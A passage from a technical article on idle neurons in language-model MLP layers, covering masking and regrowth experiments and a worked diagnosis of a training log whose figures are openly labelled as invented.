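| 6 | 32,200 of 32,768 | 98.2% | 31,730 of 32,200 | 98.5% |

The narrower model performed substantially worse and left a similar share of each layer idle. If each layer had needed only the neurons it used, the narrower model should have used nearly all of its neurons and performed as well as the wider one. The share in use across all layers did rise from 71% to 80%, but mostly because the first layer, which uses few of its neurons, had become a smaller part of the model.

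Wild and Anderson suggest that only a fraction of randomly initialised neurons start in a position that a layer can use. If so, a wide layer needs its extra neurons at the beginning, as candidates, even if it can do without most of them later. This would reconcile the two experiments, because the masking came after 50,000 steps of selection, whereas the narrower model started again with fewer candidates.

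They didn't test this explanation, but one could do so by training two narrow models, one with the original starting weights of the neurons that survived in the wide model and one with new random weights. If the starting weights matter, the first model should perform better and use more of its neurons. The loss in performance also can't be attributed to the first layer alone, because all six layers shrank at once. Whether or not the starting weights matter, the number of neurons in use at the end of training isn't the number a new model needs.

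### Regrowing idle neurons

Masking shows whether a network relies on its idle neurons, but not whether it could make use of them. Reviving them and continuing training tests the second question. Together, the two tests separate three cases:

| After masking | After regrowing | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Loss rises | Not needed | The network was using the neurons |
| Loss stays the same | Loss stays the same | The neurons are spare, or regrowth taught them nothing useful |
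| Loss stays the same | Loss falls | The neurons were idle but could have been useful |

The 2026 results on regrowth differ. When Cetin and colleagues reinitialised neurons that an activity penalty had killed, the loss barely changed, which fits the second row. When Dewulf and colleagues used their optimiser, Aurora, to prevent Muon from starving neurons of updates, the loss fell. They also report that Aurora's advantage grew with the width of the MLP, which suggests that Muon fails to train some neurons in wide layers that could be useful. However, Aurora also changes the updates to healthy neurons in the affected matrices, so this test doesn't isolate the effect of regrowth.

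*On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (2026) uses a cleaner design to compare small image classifiers with 256 units in each hidden layer. Its dense, growing and pruned networks share one set of parameters and differ only in a mask of zeros and ones, which switches off a unit's activation and gradient. A difference in results therefore can't come from the underlying architecture. Such an experiment should log gradients too, because a regrown unit may activate but receive little gradient, a state the paper calls "forward-active yet backward-starved".

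### An ambiguous log, worked through

All the numbers in this example are invented. A language model has ReLU on its gates and 8,192 neurons in its third layer. The log for that layer, taken on live training batches, contains these values:

| | Step 40,000 | Step 60,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Silent neurons | 10% | 30% |
| RMS of up-projection weights | 0.020 | 0.014 |
| Excess kurtosis of up-projection weights | 0.3 | 1.5 |
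| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |

It would be easy to conclude that the layer now needs fewer neurons and has concentrated its knowledge in a few large weights. The checks give a different picture:

1. **Measurement.** The training data changed at step 50,000. On a fixed probe set of 10 million tokens, the silent share rises only from 5% to 15%, and both halves of the probe set agree. Half of the apparent increase came from the text.
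2. **Schedule.** The learning rate began to fall at step 45,000, so it could be responsible for any of the remaining changes.
3. **Rescaling.** After setting ‖u‖ = ‖v‖ for every neuron, the excess kurtosis rises only from 0.3 to 0.4. Most of the apparent heavy tail came from neurons with different scales.
4. **Branches.** Three pairs of runs restart from step 40,000, each pair with its own data order. One run in each pair keeps the learning rate constant and the other follows the schedule. The silent share reaches 14% to 15% in all six, but the RMS stays at 0.020 when the rate is constant. The schedule explains the smaller weights but not the silent neurons.
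5. **Masking.** About 820 neurons have fallen silent since step 40,000. Masking them for another 10,000 steps changes the loss from 2.411 to 2.412, while repeated runs differ by up to 0.003. Masking the 820 least active neurons that still fire raises it to 2.430. But on chess games, which the probe set doesn't contain, masking the silent neurons raises the loss by 0.5. Forty of them turn out to fire on chess notation.
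6. **Regrowth.** Reinitialising the other 780 and training for 10,000 steps lowers the loss to about 2.404 in each of three runs. The layer wasn't using these neurons but could have done.
7. **Feature capacity.** Two crosscoders with different seeds, each trained on both checkpoints, provide feature directions in the residual stream after the layer. For the features that both crosscoders find, capacity relative to a random baseline changes less between checkpoints than it differs between seeds.

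About 780 neurons had become idle, out of the 1,640 that appeared from the log to have become unnecessary. Training could have put those idle neurons to use, and there is no detectable change in how the model divides the residual stream among its features.
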